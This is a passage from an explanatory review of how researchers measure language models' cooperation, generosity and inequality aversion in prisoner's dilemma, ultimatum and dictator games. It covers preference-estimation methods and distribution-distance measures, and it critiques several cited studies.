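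Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination games, where both players gain by matching their choices. Their scores in these games were all between 0.62 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Cooperation rate | Plays | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
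| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 72 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 87 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 61 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 68 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 56 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 616 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 378 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

*Cooperation in per cent for seven of the 25 models, from Affonso's tables.*

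The paper sometimes labels these figures as prisoner's dilemma rates, but they pool all ten cooperation games. It also compares them with a human average of 37% from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. That is a poor match for ten-round games, where players have reason to cooperate early.

#### Changes between generations

Cooperation moved in opposite directions in two families of small models. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. All six models played under the same design, so their rates are fairly comparable.

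They do not describe every model the two companies released. Among OpenAI's larger models, GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time and its successor, 3.1 Pro, 35.7%. Affonso's most striking figure, a 33-fold fall at OpenAI, compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller size class. Between Mini models, the fall was about eightfold.

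#### Different opponents, different rates

Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, themselves and a set of fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five plays per combination. The nine frontier models (the companies' most capable) played only the fixed strategies, once per combination. As a result, the number of cooperation plays per model ranges from 56 to 616. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 7.6% to 9.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

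The difference in opponents matters more than the difference in sample size, as Anthropic's models show. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 only 39.8%. Affonso suggests that cooperation increases with a model's capability. However, after round one, Opus's partners had just cooperated in 72% of rounds, and Haiku's in only 50%. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after a partner's cooperation and 5.1% after a defection, or about 37% of the time after round one (0.5 × 68.5 + 0.5 × 5.1). Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner's cooperation and 4.5% after a defection, or 68% of the time after round one. If Opus had kept those rates with partners like Haiku's, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time (0.5 × 92.8 + 0.5 × 4.5), and the gap between the models would have shrunk from 31 points to 12.

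This correction is rough and may go too far, because a cooperative model gets more cooperation from a partner that copies its moves, so Opus probably caused some of its partners' cooperation. Still, much of the difference in the headline rates could come from the choice of opponents. The conditional rates are the better comparison, and they also show Opus as the more cooperative of the two.

Affonso uses the conditional rates to sort the models into types, classing Claude Opus 4.6 as a *strict reciprocator*, close to tit-for-tat, and Gemini 3 Pro as a *grudge-holder*. Gemini gets that label because it cooperated after fewer than 3% of defections, and Affonso likens it to a strategy that never cooperates again after a single defection. These rates cannot support the distinction, because tit-for-tat itself never cooperates straight after a defection and would be a grudge-holder by the same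 rule. Identifying a grudge requires looking at what a model does when a partner who defected earlier has gone back to cooperating.

Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, cooperated less often after its partner cooperated (14.3% of rounds) than after its partner defected (22.2%), which is the reverse of reciprocity. Affonso could not determine why.

#### The last round

Game theorists reason backwards from the end of a game. A selfish player defects in round ten, the last round, because there are no later rounds in which the other player could retaliate. If both players will defect in round ten anyway, cooperating in round nine gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't play this way, and Affonso cites last-round cooperation rates of 10% to 20% for human players.

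Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in no tenth rounds, which fits a player that cooperates to gain later payoffs. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, cooperating in 55.6% of ninth rounds and 56.9% of tenth rounds. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly to Opus 4.6, but Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 61% to 32%.

Affonso suggests that the steadier Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and notes that the text they wrote before choosing refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. Affonso also concedes that these models may not reason backwards about cooperation. A model that copies its partner's last move will cooperate in round ten whenever the partner cooperated in round nine, even if it has no concern for the partner and does not notice that the game is about to end. The last-round cooperation rate is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation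 was strategic, but weaker evidence that Claude's was altruistic.

#### Cooperation and bargaining

If generosity were a single trait, cooperative models would presumably also demand little in negotiations. The researcher can check this with one of the 38 games, the *Nash demand game*, in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens at the same time. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

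When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, whether or not they were cooperative elsewhere. Affonso concludes that cooperation and aggressive bargaining are separate dimensions. But only the sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, so the comparison omits the four Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests some link between cooperation and bargaining. A low demand is ambiguous, because it both leaves more for the other player and reduces the risk of getting nothing. The finding is a reason not to infer bargaining behaviour from a cooperation rate, but it does not show that the two are unrelated.

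### Why an ultimatum offer is not an altruism score

Offers in the ultimatum game are ambiguous in the same way, because a proposer may offer more out of concern for the responder or out of fear of rejection. Araujo and Uhlig's experiment shows that these motives are hard to tell apart even when the offer is far more than fairness requires.

Six models each divided sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a human proposer, and the responder was either a person or another AI model. Each combination had at least 50 runs. The models had to give a reason along with each split.

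| Model | Average share offered | Change for each tenfold rise in the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | no clear change |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 points |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | −5.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 points |

*Ultimatum offers in the experiment by Araujo and Uhlig.*

A single average for these models depends on the mix of game versions included, because their offers differed greatly between versions. Llama 3.3 70B offered over 90% when both players were AI models. When it advised a human proposer facing an AI responder, it recommended around 20%, according to one regression. Four models offered more on average when the responder was a human instead of an AI, but Gemma offered 24 points less.

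Two models offered more than half on average, which Araujo and Uhlig call an "altruistic mode". When explaining their offers, the models emphasised the risk of rejection. Mistral 7B, for instance, advised a human to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI responder, to maximise the chance of getting something. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

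That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Mistral's advice to offer $9 leaves the proposer with at most $1, while an equal split leaves $5 if the responder accepts. For a proposer who cares only about money, offering $9 makes sense only if the responder would accept an equal split less than 20% of the time, since 0.2 × $5 = $1. Human responders reject only about 16% of offers, even though the average offer is just 40% of the money. So either the model greatly underestimated how likely the responder was to accept an equal split, or it did not reach its offer through the reasoning it wrote down. Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn that the stated reasons don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer.

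Comparing the two roles gives another reason for doubt. DeepSeek's model recommended offering about 10% when it advised a human proposer facing an AI responder. When the same model was the AI responder facing a human proposer, it required about 27% of $10, so it would have rejected the offer it recommended.

Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much of the attainable payoff each model gave up as a proposer, assuming that human responders accept offers of 25% or more and that an AI responder has the model's own threshold. This figure is no better as a measure of generosity, because it rises both when offers are generous and when they are too low to be accepted. If a responder would accept $25 of $100, a proposer who offers $68 keeps $32 instead of $75 and gives up 57% of the attainable payoff, while one who offers $10 is rejected and gives up all of it. DeepSeek's model, for example, gave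 up 100% when it advised humans facing an AI responder, because its offers were too low.

The very high offers may be specific to certain models, since the two models with average offers above half are small enough to run on a laptop. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found average offers of 30% to 47%, which is the normal human range. These lower offers are no purer a measure of altruism than the very high ones.

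### Subtracting the dictator gift

To estimate how much of an offer comes from fear of rejection, researchers can give the same model both games, with the same sum and nearly the same wording, and subtract:

strategic part = share offered in the ultimatum game − share given in the dictator game

The strategic part of an ultimatum offer is the offer minus what the same person gives in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the gift. Someone who offers $40 of $100 in the ultimatum game and gives $28 of $100 in the dictator game has a strategic part of 12 percentage points.

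Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison with ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They used instructions from an ultimatum experiment by Andersen and colleagues in north-east India and adapted them for the dictator game. The stakes ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and each model answered 150 times per condition.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Difference |
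|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.3% | 18.8% | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 37.4% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1% | 45.3% | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1% | 24.9% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 3.7% | +3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0% | 36.7% | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8% | 1.5% | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 34.7% | −11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8% | 22.5% | −26.3 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6% | 5.1% | −29.5 |

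*Averages over the five stakes, calculated from the means that Polachek and colleagues report for each stake. Model names follow the paper, although its list of identifiers gives GPT-5 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for Opus 4.1.*

Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game, and the subtraction gives a sensible result for those five. Claude Opus's ultimatum offers averaged 19%, about the same as those of the Indian participants, whose instructions encouraged low offers. Judged by those offers alone, the model looks about as generous as they were. But it gave only 3% in the dictator game, where the other player couldn't reject the offer, so nearly all of its ultimatum offer depended on the risk of rejection. GPT-5.1 gave 34% in the dictator game.

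A negative difference makes no sense as a measure of fear, since neither a selfish nor an altruistic proposer has a reason to offer less when the other player can refuse. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models failed to account for how the veto changes the game.

The wording of the prompts is another possible explanation. Both state that the proposer earns most by giving the least, but the ultimatum prompt explains this at greater length and adds that a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. A model that takes this as advice will offer very little, even if it understands the veto. The ultimatum prompt also began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. When the researchers repeated that instruction at the end, Kimi's offers rose by about 30 percentage points according to their regression, as much as the gap between its offers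 in the two games. They did not test the repeated instruction in the dictator game.

Averaging over stakes can also hide a change in the sign of the difference between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts. At three of the five stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 50% as a dictator and offered less in the ultimatum game. At 2,000 rupees, it gave 20% as a dictator and offered 40% in the ultimatum game, as expected if a proposer fears rejection.

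The difference between a model's ultimatum offer and its dictator gift is least informative when the model already gives half as dictator. A model that would give $50 out of $100 anyway has no need to offer more in the ultimatum game, so the difference can be zero even if the model would raise a lower offer to avoid rejection. Researchers who report the difference should therefore also report both shares.

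## Estimating preferences from choices

A score such as the share given summarises choices in a single game. To compare choices across games, economists write down a utility function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a value, and look for the weights in it that best fit the choices. These weights, called *social preference parameters*, measure how much inequality and the other player's payoff affect the chooser's decisions.

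The estimates look more informative than raw scores, but they depend on the formula and on the options the chooser had. Researchers often test language models by having them divide a fixed sum, which gives little information about the size of any weight.

### Utility functions

The best-known formula comes from a 1999 paper by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For two players it is

utility = own payoff − *a* × (amount the chooser is ahead) − *b* × (amount the chooser is behind)

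The letters stand for "ahead" and "behind", and at most one of those two amounts is above zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so *b* is at least as large as *a*. They also assume that *a* is at least 0 and below 1, because someone with a higher *a* would throw away money just to shrink their lead.

A dictator who gives away $30 of $100 keeps $70, which is $40 more than the recipient gets. With *a* = 0.4, the dictator's utility is 70 − 0.4 × 40 = 54.

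| Gift | Utility if *a* = 0.4 | Utility if *a* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60 | 40 |
| $30 | 54 | 46 |
| $50 | 50 | 50 |

*Three gifts from $100 under the Fehr-Schmidt formula.*

With *a* = 0.4 giving nothing is best, and with *a* = 0.6 an equal split is best. If the sum is 1 and the dictator gives a share *p* of up to one half, the formula becomes

utility = (1 − *p*) − *a* × (1 − 2*p*)

Each extra dollar given costs the dictator a dollar and shrinks the dictator's lead by two, so utility changes by 2*a* − 1, which is negative when *a* is below 0.5 and positive when it is above. A gift of 30% is therefore never the single best choice. It ties for best only when *a* = 0.5, because every gift from nothing to half then has the same utility.

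Fehr and Schmidt suggested that *a* is 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the remaining 40%. In a dictator game, 60% of such a population would give nothing and 40% would give half, for an average gift of 20%. That matches the average in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, but about half of their dictators gave an amount other than nothing or half.

Other formulas allow for gifts in between. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) describe a version by Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest that adds the square of the gap to penalise large gaps disproportionately. If the whole penalty is 0.625 times the squared gap, the best gift is exactly 30%.

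Andreoni and Miller (2002) used a formula with one number for the weight on each payoff and another for how readily the chooser trades one payoff for the other. They estimated it from dictator games in which giving the recipient a dollar cost the dictator between 25 cents and $3. As Capraro and colleagues recount, 6.2% of the dictators gave only when giving cost less than the recipient gained, as someone who cared only about the total payoff would. Andreoni and Miller needed the full formula for the 57% of dictators who did not fit any simple type.

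Charness and Rabin, also in 2002, treated utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs, with a weight on the other player's payoff that depends on who is ahead. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) shows that the Fehr-Schmidt formula can take the same form. This weight is *a* when the chooser is ahead and −*b* when behind. Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions rule out helping someone who is already richer, but Charness and Rabin allow it by letting *b* be negative. They also let the weight fall when the other player has behaved badly.

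### Allowing for noise

People and language models give different answers to the same question, so researchers need a rule for how often a chooser misses the best option. A *random-utility model* adds a random amount to the value of each option and assumes that the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the random amounts follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing an option is

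probability = exp(*v* / λ) ÷ (sum of exp(*v* / λ) over all options)

Here *v* is the option's value under the utility function and λ is the amount of noise. As λ approaches zero, the chooser always takes the best option, and when λ is very large, all options are about equally likely.

Suppose a dictator can give 0%, 30% or 50%, with *a* = 0.6 and λ = 0.1. The values of these options, as shares of the sum, are 0.40, 0.46 and 0.50. Dividing by λ gives 4, 4.6 and 5, which the formula converts to probabilities of 18%, 33% and 49%. The 30% gift is now fairly common, although under the formula it is a mistake.

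Researchers estimate the weights from the choices by *maximum likelihood*. They calculate how probable the observed choices would be under different values of the weights and the noise, and keep the values that make the choices most probable. Suppose a model answers 0% twice, 30% three times and 50% five times. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all ten answers. With λ = 0.1, it is about 20 times higher for *a* = 0.6 than for *a* = 0.4, so 0.6 is the better estimate. A computer repeats this comparison over many values.

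When a language model answers with a single token, this rule also describes exactly how the software draws the answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the formulas are identical, with the model's raw score for each token in place of *v* and the temperature in place of λ. They read these scores directly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and estimated the scores of closed models from repeated answers.

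The match does not show that the scores follow the Fehr-Schmidt formula or any other stable preference. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on investment choices and found that moving an option within the menu could change its value. Adding a clearly worse third option could also change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two over the other. Neither would happen if each option had a fixed value.

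### What a fixed sum cannot reveal

In the example with three gifts, *a* = 0.7 and λ = 0.2 produce exactly the same probabilities as *a* = 0.6 and λ = 0.1. The probabilities depend only on (2*a* − 1) / λ, so a stronger preference with more noise can be indistinguishable from a weaker one with less. Gifts above one half add a second quantity, (1 + 2*b*) / λ, but two quantities are not enough to determine the three unknowns *a*, *b* and λ, and collecting more answers to the same question does not change this.

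A fixed sum also cannot separate altruism from inequality aversion. Suppose utility includes both:

utility = own payoff + *w* × other's payoff − *c* × gap

Here *w* measures altruism and *c* measures aversion to inequality in either direction. Up to an equal split, each dollar given raises the recipient's payoff by one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so the giver's utility changes by *w* + 2*c* − 1. A mostly altruistic giver with *w* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.2 and a mostly inequality-averse giver with *w* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5 both gain 0.2 per dollar given. Both prefer to give $50, and both lose the same utility from any smaller gift. Their choices differ sharply when the recipient gets $4 for each dollar given.

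| Chooser | Best gift at $1 per dollar | Best gift at $4 per dollar | Payoffs at $4 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly altruistic | $50 | $100 | $0 and $400 |
| Mostly inequality averse | $50 | $20 | $80 and $80 |

*Two choosers whom an ordinary dictator game cannot tell apart, each with $100 to divide.*

Using several exchange rates also helps to narrow the possible range of *a*. If the recipient gets *m* dollars for each dollar given, a Fehr-Schmidt chooser who is ahead gains from giving only if *a* is above 1 / (1 + *m*). That threshold is 0.5 in the ordinary game, where *m* is 1. Zhang and colleagues also used rates of $4 and 25 cents per dollar given, for which the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8. A chooser who gives at $4 but not at $1 therefore has an *a* between 0.2 and 0.5, even if the answers contain no noise.

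To estimate *b*, researchers need options that leave the chooser behind, such as $50 for the chooser and $80 for the other player. If the alternative is $50 each, someone who dislikes being behind takes the equal split, and an altruist takes the unequal one. For this reason, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses menus with options that put the chooser ahead and options that put the chooser behind. It also estimates the weights jointly across several tasks.

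### Human estimates

Nunnari and Pozzi collected 145 estimates of people's *b* and 144 of their *a* from 40 articles. The average was 0.467 for *b* (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and 0.331 for *a* (0.266 to 0.396). Someone with these average weights would pay up to 49 cents to give a poorer player an extra dollar, and up to 32 cents to take a dollar from a richer one.

The estimates depend heavily on the task. In games where the other player also makes decisions, such as the ultimatum game, the unweighted averages were 0.63 for *b* and 0.11 for *a*. In tasks where only one person decides, such as the dictator game, they were 0.12 for *b* and 0.31 for *a*. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that *b* is higher when the other player also decides because it then includes reciprocity, such as a wish to punish a low offer.

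Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that *b* is at least as large as *a* holds for the overall averages but not for most individual results. In 83 of the 140 pairs of estimates, *a* was at least as large as *b*. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports the same pattern for 68% of its choosers. Fehr and Schmidt's upper limit of 1 on *a* fits the data better, since the highest of the 144 estimates was 0.97.

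### Ten models in a dictator game

The Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) estimated the Fehr-Schmidt weights of open-weight language models. It tested three models from Mistral, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, two of Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. It left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, so its results do not cover the most capable systems.

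In this version of the dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, B gets that share. If B rejects, A keeps everything, so a selfish A should offer nothing. In a control called the *pie game*, B chooses which of the two shares to take, so even a selfish A should split the pot equally. The eight models that played the control offered roughly half. This suggests that they understood the rules, but the evidence is weak because a model that answers "half" to any question about dividing money would also pass.

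The dictator game prompts came in three versions. One cast the model as an adviser to Player A, another told the model it was Player A, and the third described a pot to be divided between the model and the user. Each model gave about 120 answers across the three versions.

| Model | As adviser | As Player A | With the user | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
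| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | none | none |

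*Average offers and estimated weights, calculated from the regressions and the logarithms that Cook and colleagues report. The offers are for prompts that did not ask for a reason.*

Three models offered almost nothing as an adviser but about half as Player A. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the role, but the adviser prompt also includes a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible, while the Player A prompt doesn't mention a goal. The low offers may therefore come from following an instruction. Measuring the effect of the role would require a prompt that changes the role without adding the goal.

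#### Checking the estimates

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model with an estimate, except Llama 4 Maverick, is notably more inequality averse than people. They compare their results with the human averages in an earlier version of Nunnari and Pozzi's work, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022). But Nunnari and Pozzi follow the usual convention, in which α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead, while Cook and colleagues swap the two symbols.

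Cook and colleagues quote human values that, when converted from logarithms, are 0.42 for being ahead and 0.49 for being behind. In the earlier version, the averages are 0.29 for being ahead and 0.42 for being behind, so 0.42 has the wrong label and 0.49 matches neither average. The mix-up did not create the finding, because correcting the labels lowers the human benchmark for being ahead from 0.42 to 0.29, which makes the models look even further from people on that weight.

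The sizes of the weights are a more serious problem. Eight of the nine models with estimates have an *a* above 1. Taken literally, Phi 4's *a* of 1.5 means that if it had $70 and the other player had $30, it would rather destroy $40 of its own money than stay ahead. None of the models was offered that choice, and no human average in Nunnari and Pozzi's data is that high.

The estimates are this uncertain because they come from choices about how to divide a fixed sum. Multiplying 2*a* − 1, 1 + 2*b* and λ by the same number leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. For Mistral Small 3.1, the published values are *a* = 1.5, *b* = 2.1 and λ = 0.29. Its answers are fitted exactly as well by *a* = 0.88, *b* = 0.47 and λ = 0.11, where the value of *b* is the human average. The paper's standard errors do not reflect this ambiguity.

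A model that usually gives close to half has an *a* above 0.5, whatever the noise, which is higher than the human average of about 0.3. The data cannot show how much higher, and they give no basis for calling a model more averse to being behind than people are.

Even the narrower conclusion holds only for some prompts. The published weights for Mistral Small 3.1 imply an average offer of about 43%, which matches its behaviour as Player A. As an adviser it offered 1%, which would require an *a* below 0.5, so a single pair of weights cannot describe its behaviour in both roles.

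#### A model that never gives

Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, so Cook and colleagues could not estimate its preference weights. For any *a* below 0.5, reducing the noise always makes an unbroken run of zeros more probable, so no noise level fits best. They infer that the model's inequality aversion is very low, but the zeros show only that *a* is below 0.5. This result is consistent with both a completely selfish chooser (*a* = 0) and one with *a* = 0.45, who is more averse to being ahead than the average person.

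Games with different exchange rates can narrow the range of *a* for such a model. If the model also gave nothing when each dollar it gave up became $4 for the recipient, its *a* would have to be below 0.2.

#### The wording of the game

In the version with the user, the model divides the pot with the person who wrote the prompt. Both Mistral Small models offered the user much less than they offered an unnamed Player B when playing as Player A, and OLMo 2 offered about half in both cases. These results do not support something like politeness, which a chatbot might learn from being trained to please users, as the main explanation for the high offers.

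The option to reject is harder to dismiss as a problem because it appears in all three versions. Rejection in this game benefits Player A, but a model that has learned about the ultimatum game may treat it as a threat. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma 3 explained its offer of almost nothing as a gamble that the other player would accept "something rather than nothing". Both explanations fit the ultimatum game rather than this one. A model's stated reasons may not show how it reached its answer, but these suggest that some of the offers were made to avoid rejection. The estimates rest on the assumption that the model expects every offer to be accepted, so any attempt to avoid rejection is counted as inequality aversion. A dictator game, with no option to reject, would avoid the problem.

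#### Masks, personas and control vectors

Cook and colleagues also tried to change the models' behaviour in three ways. One was *prompt masking*, which kept the payoffs but disguised the game as a business decision, such as a currency trade or a rent reduction. Offers generally fell. OLMo 2 recommended 53% as an adviser in the ordinary game but averaged 22% and 6% in the two rent versions. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the currency versions.

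However, masking changes more than the label. Most of the masked prompts are requests for advice, and the Llama 4 models already offered almost nothing as advisers. One rent prompt is a question about what a landlord will probably do, so the answer is a prediction rather than a choice. A business setting also gives other reasons to be generous, such as keeping a good tenant. Gemma 3's average answer rose from zero in the ordinary game to about 13% in the rent versions, and Phi 4 still recommended a 53% discount on yen sold to an acquaintance.

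Persona prompts had little effect on most models. The researchers used 60 fictional Americans from an NVIDIA dataset, with details such as age, job and education, and collected about 25,000 answers per model. Differences between personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for each of the other six models in the comparison. The personas described people's lives without specifying how generous the model should be, so the models might still follow a direct instruction about generosity.

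The third method changes the model's internal activity rather than its prompt. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called the model "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable", and recorded how the model's activity differed. They added this difference, called a *control vector*, to the model's activity while it played. Pushing towards "rationally optimizing" moved offers towards zero, and pushing the other way moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 moved towards equal splits under an extreme setting. The vector came from the currency-trading version but also worked in the ordinary dictator game, so it was not tied to one wording. The researchers built the vector from words that describe the desired behaviour, so it may work much like a strong instruction. Its effect does not show that the model had a fixed fairness preference beforehand.

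### Gemma in the ultimatum game

Researchers can estimate *b* from an ultimatum game, because the responder has to decide whether to accept less than the proposer gets. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, accepting a share *s* below one half is worth *s* − *b* × (1 − 2*s*), and rejecting is worth zero. The responder therefore accepts any share of at least *b* / (1 + 2*b*), which is 25% when *b* = 0.5.

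Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-7B, an older and smaller relative of Gemma 3, play both roles with sums from 2 to 10. They estimated *b* as 0.454 from the lowest offer the model usually accepted, and *a* as 0.542 from its average offer as proposer. They describe this as a reversal of the human pattern, in which people mind being behind more than being ahead.

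The estimate of *b* does not fit the behaviour that Corazzini and colleagues report. A responder with *b* = 0.454 rejects offers below about 24%, such as 1 or 2 out of 10, yet they state that Gemma accepted any positive offer. Part of the problem is that offers had to be whole numbers, so the estimate can depend heavily on the sums chosen. Accepting 1 out of 10 shows that *b* is at most 0.125, while accepting 1 out of 3 shows only that it is at most 1. The value of *a* is also doubtful, because a proposer who fears rejection makes high offers even with no aversion to being ahead.

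A low *b* would at least agree with other studies. Wang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested accepted lower offers than people do, and that GPT accepted $1 in all 100 runs. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, estimated a higher *a* and a lower *b* for an earlier generation of models than for people. The exception was LLaMa 2 13B, which rejected every offer and so got a very large *b*. No value of *b* really explains this, since even a responder who hates being behind should accept an equal split.

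Whether the reversed order is unusual depends on the human baseline. Across all of Nunnari and Pozzi's estimates, it is slightly more common than the order Corazzini and colleagues call typical. But in strategic games like this one, people's average *b* is well above their average *a*, so a model that accepts almost any offer as a responder and offers nearly half as a proposer differs from most human groups. The raw acceptances and offers show this difference more reliably than the two estimated weights.

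## Comparing a model's choices with the spread of human choices

A model can match the human average without behaving like any person. Suppose 100 people each divide $100 in a dictator game, and 40 of them give nothing while 60 give half, for an average of $30. A model that gives $30 every time has the same average, but none of the 100 people made that choice. People in real dictator games are less sharply divided, but their choices still cluster at nothing and half.

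Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions, meaning the share of choices at each amount. A *distribution distance* measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical.

### Three ways to measure distance

| Chooser | $0 | $10 | $30 | $50 | Average gift | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% | $30 | 0 | $0 |
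| "Always $30" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | $30 | 1 | $24 |
| "Always $50" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | $50 | 0.4 | $20 |
| "$10 or $50" | 0% | 40% | 0% | 60% | $34 | 0.4 | $4 |

*An invented population and three invented models, with each model's distance from the people.*

*Total variation* is half the sum of the differences between the shares, ignoring their signs:

total variation = ½ × Σ | *p* − *q* |

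Here *p* is the share of people who choose an amount, *q* is the share of the model's answers at that amount, and the sum runs over all amounts. Without the ½, the result is the *L1 distance*. The "always $50" model differs from the people by 0.4 at $0 and by 0.4 at $50, so its total variation is ½ × 0.8 = 0.4. This means 40% of its answers would have to change to match the people. The "always $30" model never chooses an amount that the people chose, so its total variation is 1, the maximum.

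The "$10 or $50" model also scores 0.4, although it differs from the people only in giving $10 where they give nothing. This is because total variation depends only on whether the amounts are the same, not on how far apart they are.

The *Wasserstein distance* takes this into account. It is the smallest average distance the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones. For the "always $50" model, 40% of the answers have to move from $50 to $0, which gives 0.4 × $50 = $20. For the "$10 or $50" model, the same share has to move only $10, which gives $4. For the "always $30" model, 40% move down by $30 and 60% move up by $20, which gives $12 + $12 = $24. Researchers often divide the result by the range of possible choices so that they can average it over games with different stakes.

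The model with the correct average is therefore the farthest from the human choices. A model that gives only one answer gets closest by giving the human median, which is $50 here. Even a program that picks every amount from $0 to $100 equally often has a distance of only $21, which is closer than the "always $30" model, so researchers should also report the distance for random choice.

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how poorly one distribution serves as a forecast of choices that follow another:

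KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* × log₂(*p* / *q*)

KL divergence is given here in bits and depends on which distribution comes first. With the model first, the "always $50" model has a divergence of log₂(1 / 0.6) = 0.74 bits. With the people first, the divergence is infinite, because 40% of people give nothing and the model never does. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) avoids infinite values by mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into every distribution. Over the four amounts in the table, this changes the infinite value to 2.5 bits, but mixing in 0.1% would give 3.8 bits. KL figures from studies with different corrections are therefore not comparable. Like total variation, KL divergence ignores how far apart the amounts are.

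### How far apart people are from each other

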